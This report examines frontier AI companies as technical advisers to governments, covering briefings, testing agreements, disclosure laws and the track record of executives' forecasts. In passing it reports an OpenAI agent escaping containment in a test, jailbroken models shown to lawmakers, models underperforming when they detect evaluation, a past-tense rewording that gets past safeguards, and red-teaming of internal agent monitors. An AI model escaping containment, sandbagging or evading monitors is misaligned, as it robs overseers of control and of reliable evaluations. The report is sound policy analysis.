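# Frontier AI developers as technical advisers to governments, and how officials weigh what they say

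## How AI developers advise governments

Governments that want to know what artificial intelligence can do often ask the companies that build it. The most important are the frontier developers, which train AI models at or near the highest level of capability reached at the time. In the United States in late 2026, they are chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, formerly xAI. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* lists those five and the chipmaker Nvidia as the firms whose leaders signed voluntary safety standards at the White House that autumn. Microsoft also trains its own models, and Chinese developers such as DeepSeek are not far behind.

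A developer sees the test results of an unreleased model, and learns of accidents in its own laboratories, before any official does. Economists call this an information asymmetry, meaning that one side knows relevant facts that the other does not. Officials need those facts to decide whether to restrict a model's release or how fast a water utility should patch its software. But the developer has a financial stake in what they decide. Its advice may be the best available and still be biased, and officials can seldom tell from the briefing alone how biased it is.

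### Measurements, judgments and recommendations

Officials ask developers for measurements, technical forecasts and recommendations. A measurement is a record of what an existing model did on a given test under given conditions. A technical forecast is a judgment about what AI systems will or will not be able to do, such as whether next year's models will be able to break into a bank's network unaided. A recommendation is a proposal about what the government should do.

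Cyber capability shows how far a developer's knowledge extends. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company held it back from general release. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tested it on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. Mythos completed the attack in 3 of 10 runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 2 of 10, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026), and no earlier model had finished it. The difference of one run in ten is too small to rank the two models. Running the test required access to the models, which their developers had first.

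The forward-looking question was how long defenders had before other models could match Mythos. When Mythos appeared, defenders had been led to expect a head start, but within a month, Axios reported, it was shrinking faster than expected because GPT-5.5 had nearly caught up. Someone at OpenAI who had watched GPT-5.5 in training was well placed to foresee this, more so than someone at Anthropic, for whom it was a rival's unreleased model. Access to one company's systems helps with judgments about where AI is going, but it isn't enough to answer a question about the whole field.

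Technical knowledge alone does not settle what to do about such models. Anthropic kept Mythos from the public, while OpenAI chose a tiered release for GPT-5.4-Cyber, its own cyber model of that spring. The comparison is loose because the models were not identical, but both companies knew their own products well and still chose different policies. Someone has to weigh the harm an attacker could do with the model against the harm to a small utility that has to defend itself without it, and decide who should bear it. A developer has no more right to make that decision than anyone else. Spencer Overton, a law professor at George Washington University, spoke to members of Congress at a roundtable that the Associated Press covered in April 2026. He said constituents look to the people they elected for protection, not to companies.

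A developer's recommendations can still be useful, because many rest on technical premises that the developer knows well, such as whether a safeguard will hold or how long a test takes. An official can accept the premises and reject the proposal. In July 2026, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, spoke in Washington of a need to "pace" AI as models grow more capable. MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* reported that in October Scott Kupor, a vice chair of President Trump's AI task force, argued against a broad slowdown, saying that other countries would carry on regardless. Altman knows a great deal about how quickly his company's models improve, but running OpenAI gives him no special knowledge of whether Beijing would respond to an American slowdown.

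In practice the three are mixed, sometimes within a sentence. Anthropic executives gave members of the House Homeland Security Committee a live demonstration of Mythos in May. GovExec's *House Homeland panel gets a rare look at advanced AI tool* (2026) quotes a committee aide who attended as saying that it had "reinforced the urgency" of getting such models into the hands of federal agencies. The members had watched a model find flaws in software, which is an informal measurement. Saying that agencies should have the product is a recommendation, and one from which its maker would profit. The aide drew the conclusion and Anthropic may never have pressed it, but the demonstration alone could not support it, because the decision also depends on price, security, rival products and the agencies' ability to use the tool.

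### The channels of advice

Developers give much of their advice in closed briefings. On 23 April 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic briefed staff of the House Homeland Security Committee on their new cyber models in separate classified sessions. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026) cites a committee aide, who said the sessions covered the consequences for critical infrastructure and a White House memo accusing China of copying American models on an industrial scale. Such briefings were routine for both companies. OpenAI said it had held several with House and Senate committees that week, as well as one at the White House, and Anthropic described its session as part of an "ongoing engagement" with congressional staff. Holding separate sessions let the staff compare the two competitors' accounts, which people outside the room could not do.

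A briefing can also influence people quickly. That same week, members of the committee watched a demonstration of jailbroken models, which have been manipulated into bypassing their safeguards. It included ways of using the models to carry out a school shooting or a bombing. Afterward, Representative August Pfluger, a Texas Republican, called it "very scary" and asked for guardrails, Axios reported. A closed meeting can also cover several kinds of advice. In July, Altman talked with lawmakers about the capabilities of OpenAI's coming models, cybersecurity and the framework for AI policy, according to the Free Press Journal. The talks came weeks after the company disclosed that one of its AI agents had escaped containment during a test. When a reporter asked whether OpenAI might have hacked other systems, Altman said it could have.

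Public hearings leave a record that others can check. *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security* (Hendrix, 2026) provides a transcript of one held on 4 June. The witnesses were a Google vice president for threat intelligence, the head of the Frontier Model Forum (an industry body), the chief executive of a security company and an analyst from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for civil liberties online. The chairman, Andy Ogles, argued in his opening remarks that the federal government must not be the last to understand what these models can do. In written testimony, the Forum's director cites UK AISI's evaluation of GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's own documentation for Mythos, and describes an earlier forecast as "largely on point" (Meserole, 2026). Readers can look up the sources in the footnotes. Staff who attended the classified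 sessions in April may have had better information, but the public cannot check it in the same way.

Roundtables are less structured, and the people who know most are not always the ones who answer. At the April roundtable where Overton spoke, several lawmakers expressed concern about what Anthropic had disclosed about Mythos. Representative Eli Crane asked whether anyone on the panel thought the AI race might be "engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, replied that he did not think AI would kill us, and urged the government to fund safety research. None of the panellists AP quoted worked for a frontier developer.

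Testing agreements give officials access to the model itself instead of a description of it. On 5 May 2026 the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre, then called CAISI and since the autumn CAISSI, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. They allow for pre-release testing, in which a government body or other third party evaluates a model before the public can use it. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that the centre had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, and that developers often provide versions with safeguards reduced or removed so that testers can see what the models can do without them. According to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*, OpenAI and Anthropic signed similar agreements in August 2024 and have since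 renegotiated them. Such testing measures existing models, and evaluators can judge the next one only by extrapolating from those they have tested.

An advisory post lets a person advise on more than one subject and at more than one meeting. Goldman (2026, *Trump taps Zuckerberg, Huang, Ellison for tech advisory council*) reported in March that Trump had appointed the heads of Meta and Nvidia and the executive chairman of Oracle to his Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, but not Musk or Altman. The first 13 members included only one working academic, the physicist John Martinis (Mervis, 2026, *Trump’s New Science Panel Is Stuffed With High-Tech Billionaires*). The council's membership began to matter more in October, when Trump's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, decided to commission a report from the council on the risks of AI (NDTV, *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission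 Report On Technology's Risks*). This means that a council that includes Meta's chief executive is to assess the risks of technology that Meta develops.

Statutory reports contain information that the law requires companies to disclose. Some jurisdictions already have disclosure laws for frontier developers, but in Congress the idea was still a proposal at the end of 2026. Johnson (2026), in *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*, describes the outline of a SAFE AI Act that two Democrats and a Republican introduced in November. It would require companies to publish and follow safety frameworks and to disclose their practices in autonomous research and development, with civil penalties for violations. At a hearing on 2 December, Representative Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, doubted that a rule that takes Congress two or three years to write would still fit the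 technology when it took effect.

The Trump administration has preferred voluntary reporting. Its task force is drafting protocols under which companies would warn the government early of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), citing the news site Semafor, reports that the task force's chairs and company leaders agreed on 3 December to deadlines under the nonbinding White House accord of September, including one to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month. Companies can still decide what to leave out of voluntary reports, and the officials who read them may not know what is missing.

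### Technical access and standing with government

An adviser's technical access is easy to confuse with their standing with government. Technical access is current, first-hand knowledge of unreleased models and how they are built. Standing with government is an ongoing relationship with officials, such as a contract, a testing agreement, an advisory post or a regular briefing. Each comes in degrees, and a person may have either without the other.

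| Technical access | Standing with government | Kind of person |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Executive of a developer with government agreements |
| Yes | Weak or damaged | Executive of a developer out of favour |
| Partial or none | Yes | Trusted supplier or investor |
| None | None | Academic with no post, contract or regular briefing |

Altman in the summer of 2026 belongs in the top row, as an insider with a standing role, because he had both technical access and standing. He had no seat on the advisory council, but he was due to meet the White House chief of staff that week. The Free Press Journal, citing CNBC, also reported that he had read the administration's draft framework for reviewing advanced models before the framework's release. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* conflicts with that report, listing OpenAI among the firms that had not yet seen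 the details on the day the White House was to brief them.

By that spring, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after a dispute over safeguards, which complicated the company's dealings across the government. The National Security Agency was nevertheless testing Anthropic's Mythos, according to Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026), in the same week that OpenAI began briefing members of the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Anthropic's executives continued to brief Congress, where members asked them about the Pentagon dispute, and by September the company's leader was signing the White House accord. This suggests that a company's standing depends on the office and the time, so it can be out of favour with one department while useful to another.

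A developer's standing may also affect how officials receive much the same technical fact. In June OpenAI released an updated cyber model that rivalled Mythos, and Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026) reported that OpenAI met far less political resistance than Anthropic had. The comparison is only suggestive, because it concerns a product release rather than advice, and officials may have had undisclosed reasons for treating the two companies differently.

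David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was Trump's AI czar until earlier in 2026, has standing without full access. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* describes his expertise as investment, not the technical evaluation of models. The task force has put him in charge of its risk study, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*. Academics can have standing too, as Martinis, the physicist on the advisory council, does. The bottom row is for people with neither standing nor access, including most university researchers who study AI from published papers and public products. A person who has never had technical access to the systems in question is an outsider, whatever their standing.

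Former employees who had technical access fall between these categories. Their technical knowledge is current when they leave but becomes less relevant with each new model, though their knowledge of how the company makes decisions may stay useful longer. Their standing also varies, since some enter government and others arrive in Washington with no connections. AP reports that in September an engineer little known outside Anthropic resigned with a warning about the dangers of AI development, and that Trump later made a series of policy changes. This sequence does not establish that the resignation caused the changes.

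If officials cared only about accuracy, advisers' standing would matter to them only as far as it reflected their accuracy. Two executives with the same access who made the same prediction would get the same hearing, even if one was in favour and the other was not, and an investor's view of next year's models would carry less weight than either's. Kupor has said that the task force does not intend to wait for companies to vouch for their own work, which suggests that at least some officials see the problem. Whether the developers' advice is accurate is a separate question from whether officials weigh it by its accuracy or by who gives it.

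## What developers know before governments do

A developer's forecast is worth an official's time only if the developer knows something relevant that the official can't learn elsewhere. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a scientific review with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, describes what developers know and outsiders mostly don't, including the data that went into a model, the safety problems that arose during development and the results of the company's own tests. Leading companies also have internal systems more capable than any the public can use. Outsiders can't close this gap by building their own model, because developing a state-of-the-art one costs hundreds of millions of dollars. If costs keep growing about 3.5-fold a year, the largest training runs will cost more than $1 billion by 2027.

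Some of this secrecy is reasonable, because describing training data gives away trade secrets and may weaken a company's security. A company may also keep quiet because it used copyrighted material without permission, and an official who gets no answer can't tell which reason applies. For forecasting, though, the training data matters less than five other things a company knows: how its unreleased models perform, how results improve with computing power, how much its own staff rely on its models, what has gone wrong, and what it will train next.

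### Unreleased models

While training a model, the developer saves copies of it, known as checkpoints. By testing these in order, the developer can see which skills are improving and how quickly, before everyone else learns the final scores on launch day.

A hypothetical example shows how large a developer's head start could be. Suppose that the length of task models can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need, doubles every four months, and that a developer sees a new model three months before anyone outside. Three months is three-quarters of a doubling, so the new model can complete tasks 2^(3/4), or about 1.7, times as long as the best public model can. If the public model can manage ten-hour tasks, the developer's can manage tasks of about 17 hours. With a doubling time of seven months, the factor would be only about 1.35.

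The calculation assumes a trend so regular that an outsider with public data could work out the 17 hours without seeing the model. Seeing a model early is most useful when it departs from the trend, which the example rules out. The calculation also assumes that one company's next model will be the world's next leading model, although a rival may have an equally good one in its own laboratory, as OpenAI nearly did when Anthropic announced Mythos. It leaves out how often the model fails, what it costs to run, and whether its safeguards hold, which may matter more to an official.

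The head start also matters less the further ahead an official looks. Over two years, task length grows 64-fold if it doubles every four months and 16-fold if it doubles every six. Seeing one model three months early gives a developer little evidence about which rate is right.

A government's nearest substitute for developers' own knowledge is pre-release testing, under agreements like those the US Commerce Department's testing centre has signed. Testers who see only the finished model learn how capable it is but not how quickly it improved during training. An agreement that included a few checkpoints, or versions of the model saved during training, would be more useful to a forecaster.

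### Computing power and results

Developers also know how much better their models get when they use more computing power to train them. A developer trains a series of small models, plots each one's error against the number of calculations used to train it, and extends the curve to the size of its planned run. On logarithmic axes the points often lie close to a straight line, so the developer can estimate a large model's error before paying to train it. Outsiders have the published curves but not the developer's current ones, which reflect its own data and methods.

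Such a curve predicts average error better than it predicts any one skill. Bengio and colleagues explain that a developer may train a model to predict the next word in a text even though the developer wants an accurate and useful assistant, and that these two aims only partly overlap. A small drop in error could come with a large improvement at breaking into networks, or with no improvement.

Without developers' scaling curves, a government can still count chips to estimate how large a training run a company could attempt. Barnett (2026), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wants governments to keep the option of halting AI development. He notes in *The Closing Window* that most of the world's AI computing power sits in relatively few large data centres, and that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, which makes such an estimate feasible. Estimating how good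 the resulting model would be is much harder, because training methods keep improving. The estimates Barnett collects suggest that the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year.

At the two ends of that range, a developer might match a model that took 10^26 operations to train with about 3 × 10^25 a year later, or with less than 2 × 10^24. An official who counted every chip correctly could therefore misjudge the chips' effective computing power by a factor of 20 after one year and 400 after two. A developer can measure its own rate of improvement, though not its rivals'. Chip counts also leave out some gains made after training, since developers can make a model more capable by letting it use more computing power on each answer.

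### Internal deployment

A company that uses its models to build the next ones can see whether AI is speeding up AI research. If it is, a trend fitted to past years will forecast too little progress, and the company may know this well before it appears in public data. Researchers call such use internal deployment, but they define the term differently. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) uses it for systems available only within the company. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) uses it for any model that does privileged work within the company, such as research or generating training data, even if customers can also use it. The wider definition is better for forecasting, because a model speeds up research just as much whether or not it is also on sale.

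Anthropic has published some evidence of this kind about Mythos Preview. Charnock and colleagues cite its statements that staff used the model widely late in its development and that it made them four times as productive on average. The figure is self-reported, and an average can hide large differences between kinds of work. Even if it is right, models would not necessarily improve four times as fast, because researchers also have to wait for experiments to finish and for chips to run them on. But without such a figure, an official would have to guess whether the effect was large or negligible.

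A company's internal use of its models is unusually hard to observe from outside. When a company sells a model, customers complain about it, researchers test it and competitors study it. Kwon and Casper point out that a model used inside the company produces none of these signals. It may also differ from the public version. Internally, companies often use "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request, and may let them change code or start training runs. Regulators see more in other risky industries. American nuclear regulators have inspectors on site, and drug companies submit trial protocols before testing begins.

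Officials could instead ask for indicators. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers report how internal models score on tests of software and AI research work, what share of the company's internal computing those models use, and whether they typically work for minutes, hours or days without human direction. Developers would also report what share of changes to their training process human experts review. They would report test scores with each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever came sooner. A shift of computing power and staff towards internal use would suggest that the automation of research was speeding up.

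If a developer published these numbers, a rival could learn that a new model was coming, or conclude that it had to speed up its own automation. Charnock and colleagues therefore propose that developers publish summaries and give the details to regulators or auditors in confidence. This protects the developer's secrets, but a regulator still needs some way to check the numbers, because the developer produces them.

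### Incidents and failed safeguards

When a model bypasses a control, the developer learns something about its abilities that planned tests may have missed. A company that logs these events well can also see whether they are becoming more common, which helps it predict how the next model will behave. Near misses, in which nobody comes to harm, are especially informative because outsiders rarely hear of them.

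*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) describes the public AI Incident Database, which has more than 2,000 reports, all about tangible harm from systems already in use. The paper proposes that developers also report near misses to governments, independent experts and one another. A developer would receive information only if it contributed some. Several co-authors worked at Google DeepMind, so the idea had some support within the industry.

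A government without access to the logs can ask outsiders to attack the safeguards. Charnock and colleagues report that David Rein of METR, an organisation that tests AI models, spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring the AI agents it uses internally. He could do this only because Anthropic gave him access. He found several vulnerabilities that the company had missed, although it had built the systems and had far more information about them than he did.

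### The next training run

A company's plans help forecasters see what it will attempt next. Someone who knows that a training run ten times larger than the last will start in March can give a government months of warning, while an outsider has to infer this from the trend in earlier runs. But plans are weaker evidence than test results, because runs fail, chips arrive late, and a company that is raising money has reason to overstate its plans.

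Kolt and colleagues proposed that developers describe current and upcoming training runs to governments, including each model's design, data, computing power and training objectives. Rival developers would not see this information, because it is commercially sensitive. The United States had already begun something similar under President Biden's 2023 executive order, which required developers to tell the federal government about training models with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on genetic sequences. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

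Without such reports, officials can use data-centre construction, electricity contracts and what companies tell investors to estimate the largest training run a company could carry out by a certain date. They can't tell from these whether the company will use the capacity for one large run, for many small ones, or to serve customers.

### What disclosure laws require

Governments have begun to require developers to disclose some of this information. In September 2025 California's governor signed the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026. According to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), the act applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. Those with annual revenue above $500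 million have the heaviest duties. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from internal use of their models. None of the six main obligations the article lists concerns plans for future training runs.

SB 53 covers models that are never released to the public. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a developer must describe its safeguards and explain why it thinks they are adequate before using a frontier model extensively inside the company. It must also address the risk that the model will evade the company's oversight.

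Legislators weakened the bill late in its passage. According to a committee analysis for the California State Assembly, they limited some categories of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. That is a small penalty for a company that spends hundreds of millions on a model. According to another analysis for the California Legislature, they also removed risk assessments of internal models from the public disclosures and had summaries sent to the state in confidence. Officials can therefore learn things from these summaries that independent scientists can't check.

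It is less clear how far officials can check them. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer was Scott Singer, describes a bargain in which the state trusts companies to manage risks and disclose their evidence, while government bodies verify their claims. Kwon and Casper find no independent means of verification in the statute, which requires summaries but not the underlying test data. The two accounts partly agree, since Ziosi and her co-authors also say that California must strengthen its capacity for evaluation and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. One co-author has since joined Anthropic and one of the report's advisers has joined OpenAI, so even independent reviews of these laws come from a small group of people who move between outside policy work and the developers.

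New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and its amendments in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so no developer had to give the state a risk summary by the end of 2026. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), closely follows California's law. Developers may redact their published documents to protect trade secrets or security, but must describe what they removed and keep the full version for five years. The state's first annual report on incidents, which will anonymise and combine the information, is due in 2028.

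The definition of an incident matters for forecasting. Under New York's text, a loss of control counts if it causes death or injury. An escape from a test that hurt nobody, like the one OpenAI disclosed in July, would usually count only if the model had deceived its developer to get around controls, in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Deception during a test designed to provoke it would not count. Most near misses would therefore go unreported.

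AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that Illinois has passed a law of the same type. Other states have considered similar bills, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes a consensus forming around published safety frameworks, even though the federal government has opposed state regulation.

The European Union's rules for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, and a code of practice gives the details for companies that sign it. In January 2026, Kwon and Casper concluded that the rules probably cover most internal models that a company puts to practical use, though the boundaries remained untested. A developer does not have to provide the detailed report, with its test results, until it places the model on the market. According to Charnock and colleagues, that report must also describe how the company has used the model to develop other models. This information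 is valuable to forecasters, but they may receive it only after the company has used the model in this way.

| | California | New York | European Union (January 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of duties | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2025 |
| Reports on internal use | Confidential risk summary, normally every three months | Confidential risk summary, normally every three months | Mainly a high-level account of safety procedures until the model goes on the market |
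| Deadline for incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Duty to report serious incidents throughout the model's life |
| Who judges whether a changed model needs a new report | The developer | The developer | The developer |

The last row matters because internal models change all the time. Kwon and Casper imagine a company that assesses a system in January and then adjusts it daily through February, adding tools and training it on the company's own code. By March the system may be far more capable, although the company could have judged each change too small to report. The next quarterly summary might mention the result, but an official who relied on the January summary would have outdated information for much of the spring.

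### The circularity problem

Kwon and Casper also describe how a regulator can struggle, before any report comes in, to establish that the law covers an internal model. A regulator normally has to establish that an activity is covered before it can demand information about it and then decide whether the company has complied. For an internal model, coverage depends on how much computing power went into it, what it can do and how the company uses it. Only the company knows these things, and the regulator can't compel it to reveal them until it has shown that the law applies.

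One example is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill from September 2025. It would let the Energy Department demand code, training data and even the model from any developer the law covers, but the department would have to know whom to ask. The bill's ban on deploying a model without complying would take effect only when the model left the company's hands. A developer could run a powerful system internally for years, in breach of its duty to take part, and the department might never find out unless a whistleblower came forward.

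This argument is weaker for the companies that matter most today. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are publicly known to train frontier models, so a regulator can write to them without any secret information. The problem is more serious for a newcomer that has announced nothing, and for individual systems inside the well-known companies. New York addresses the problem of newcomers by requiring large developers to register, which California does not do. Registration tells the state which companies are large developers, but not which models they are running.

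Legislators can also make the duty to report automatic, so that companies must declare themselves without waiting for a regulator to find them. New York's definition of a frontier developer covers a company that has begun training a model and intends to pass the threshold, so a company can fall under the law before its model exists. A company could still break the law by keeping quiet, and the state would then depend on whistleblowers or on signs such as large purchases of chips. The threshold will also become outdated. If training methods improve as fast as Barnett's estimates suggest, developers will soon be able to match today's frontier models with fewer than 10^26 operations.

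### The limits of insider knowledge

An official with complete access to a company's records would still be uncertain, because the company is uncertain too. Bengio and colleagues report that developers can't always predict what behaviour will emerge when they train a model. Testing before release can't reveal every way it may fail. Researchers have got past safeguards by rewording a harmful request in the past tense. Millions of users of a public model try things its developer never thought of, so outsiders sometimes discover what it can do before the developer does.

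Good test results can also mislead the developers who see them first. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which researchers adjusted language models to sound warmer. The models' error rates rose by 10 to 30 percentage points on topics such as medical advice and conspiracy theories, but their scores on standard tests stayed about the same. A newer problem is that models increasingly distinguish tests from ordinary use, and in experiments some have performed below their ability when evaluated.

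Tests also become less useful for comparing models as scores approach the maximum. Charnock and colleagues recommend RE-Bench for tracking internal models' ability in AI research and SWE-Bench Pro for software, but both may already be too easy for the most capable systems. If one model scores 97% and its successor 99%, the successor could be slightly or vastly better. The developer learns that a test has become too easy before outsiders do, and can write a harder one, but a new test has no past results from which to draw a trend. In the hypothetical case above, a developer whose tests stopped at ten hours would know that its new model had passed them all, but not whether it could manage 17 hours or 40.

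People inside a company don't all know the same things or draw the same conclusions. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers disclose how many employees can use internal models and how senior they are, since companies may restrict access by tier. An executive who briefs a minister may be passing on colleagues' findings about a system he has hardly used. The engineer who resigned from Anthropic in September gave a public warning, while the company's executives went on training new models. According to Kwon and Casper, California's law allows for such disagreements by requiring large developers to give safety staff an anonymous channel for raising concerns and monthly updates on the company's response. New York's clause on quarterly reports to the state requires a summary of any risk assessment but does not mention dissent, so a developer could comply without telling the state that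 some of its own researchers thought the assessment was wrong.

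## How accurate companies' own forecasts have been

If inside knowledge makes developers better forecasters, it should show in their record. That record is short, because few of their executives' statements about the future give both a quantity and a date, and only some of those dates have passed. The forecasts that can be checked here come from Anthropic and OpenAI. Any such record is harder on people who commit to numbers, since those who don't can't get them wrong.

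### Ninety percent of the code

On 10 March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" within three to six months. In twelve months, he said, "we may be in a world" where AI wrote essentially all of it. He added that programmers would still have to decide what the software was for, how to design it and whether it was secure (Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025).

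Three days later, Fortune (2025) reported that AI would be writing 90% of "all the code produced", and wrote in the caption under Amodei's photograph that AI would be writing all code by the same time next year. Fortune left out Amodei's "may". It also left out that he had never specified whose code he meant, and that he introduced the forecast with "what we are finding", which could refer to Anthropic alone.

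The most careful outside assessment is *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, published by the AI safety group Redwood Research a little over seven months after the forecast. It concludes that the forecast was probably false even if Amodei meant only code at his own company, the reading most favorable to him. It estimates that AI was writing about half of the lines that Anthropic's staff merged into the company's shared code, although a minority of teams had reached 90%. The share was probably closer to 90% than 50% if it includes scripts that people run once and discard. If Amodei meant code by all professional programmers, the forecast was much less accurate. The estimate of one half draws partly on private conversations with Anthropic employees, which readers cannot check.

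Amodei judged his own forecast more favorably. In September 2025 he put the share of code written by AI at "70, 80, 90%". Later, in an interview with Marc Benioff of Salesforce, he said the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and at several companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether he meant 90% of all code at Anthropic, Amodei said this was true on many teams, but not uniformly. Many journalists reported his first answer. Redwood Research concludes that people shouldn't put much trust in Amodei's off-the-cuff statements, even about simple facts, but should believe specific claims in Anthropic's formal documents because more people check them. This is awkward for officials, since much of what they hear in briefings is closer to an interview than to a formal document.

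Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, attributes more than 80% of the code merged in May to Claude, the company's model, up from low single digits before February 2025. The company's leaders had publicly claimed 90% or more, but a footnote explains that they were including scripts and experimental code. Anthropic considers the 80% figure conservative because its system for tracing code misses some of Claude's work and some of the remaining lines are auto-generated rather than written by people. So 14 months after the forecast, it was still unclear whether Claude had reached 90% on the stricter measure. Redwood had guessed that this would take 9 to 15 months, and most of that range had also passed by May.

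Amodei was right about the direction of change but expected it too soon. Redwood put the penalty for this miss at "a little over 1 bit", a logarithmic unit that forecasters use to compare predictions. If his middle guess was four and a half months, he implicitly gave AI about a 65% chance of reaching 90% within six months and a 35% chance of missing. A sceptic who put the chance of a miss at 75% would have given the actual outcome about 2.1 times as much probability (0.75/0.35), an advantage of log₂(2.1), or about 1.1 bits. Even a sceptic who was certain of a miss would have gained only 1.5 bits. An official who had trusted Amodei and the first sceptic equally should now favour the sceptic by about two to one on similar questions, which is far from enough reason to stop listening to Amodei.

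### The research intern

OpenAI's best-known forecast is about its own research. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, which cites Engadget, Sam Altman predicted in October 2025 that AI would be doing an intern's research work by September 2026 and that a fuller AI researcher would follow by March 2028. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had met the first deadline "according to our measurements". It defined an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

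The evidence published with the announcement shows that OpenAI's researchers rely heavily on AI agents. By mid-August, the research organisation was running 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. But as eWeek points out, this ratio measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. Human interns need help too, so this doesn't refute the claim. Whether the claim holds depends on how much help an "intern" may have, which OpenAI's definition doesn't specify beyond the phrase "under human direction".

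| Forecast, with key words | Made | Deadline | Result | Who judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei: AI "writing 90 percent of the code" | March 2025 | June to September 2025 | Probably missed; about half of merged code at Anthropic in the autumn | Redwood Research |
| Amodei: "may" be writing "essentially all of the code" | March 2025 | March 2026 | Not reached on merged code, which stood above 80% in May | Anthropic, from its own records |
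| Amodei, on models at the company's third risk level: "We may actually hit that this year" | March 2025 | End of 2025 | Safeguards for that level in use from May 2025, as a precaution | Anthropic |
| Altman: an "automated research intern" | October 2025 | September 2026 | Declared met | OpenAI |
| Anthropic: tasks that take a skilled person "days could come into range this year" | June 2026 | End of 2026 | Depends on the meaning of "days" | Nobody independent |
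| Altman: an "automated AI researcher" | October 2025 | March 2028 | Open | |
| Amodei: models "as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners" across many fields | March 2025 | March 2027 to March 2029 | Open | |

Anthropic's third risk level, ASL-3, is for models that could let an unskilled person do chemical, biological or radiological weapons work that now requires something like a doctorate in virology. In May 2025 the company released Claude Opus 4 with the safeguards for that level because it could not rule out that the model needed them. An official who heard Amodei in March would have had two months' useful warning. It remained uncertain whether the model had reached the level, and Anthropic itself had written the definition, run the tests and made the decision.

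The forecast about tasks that take days shows that models can improve beyond what a test can measure. Anthropic based it on measurements by METR, which estimates the length of task that a model completes about half the time. METR had already estimated this length at 16 hours or more for Mythos Preview, close to the limit of what its tasks could measure. Sixteen hours is two working days, so on one reading the forecast had come true before Anthropic made it. On a stricter reading, such as a working week, METR would have needed new tasks to check it.

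Only the forecast in the last row came with a probability. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that he was "maybe 70 or 80 percent" confident, and that people might spend the next ten years laughing at him. A stated probability makes a forecast fairer to grade, but graders will still have to decide what counts as a model being as intelligent as a Nobel laureate.

Companies have also guessed too low. In early 2026, Anthropic's business grew much faster than the company had planned for. Such a plan may be better evidence of what a company believes than an interview, because the company spends money based on the plan. Mark Zuckerberg, by contrast, said in July 2026 that AI agents had advanced more slowly than he expected. He deserves credit for admitting this, but nobody can score an expectation unless the person who held it stated it, with a date, before the result was known.

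### Forecasters outside the companies

Outsiders have tried to forecast the same technology with more formal methods. *AI 2027*, published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, describes a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work at OpenAI. The scenario is unusually easy to check because it gives a sequence of events with dates and numbers. The group later graded the opening part and found that measurable progress had been somewhat slower than in the scenario. This is self-grading again, but anyone can redo it from the original text, which isn't possible with the share of code that Claude writes.

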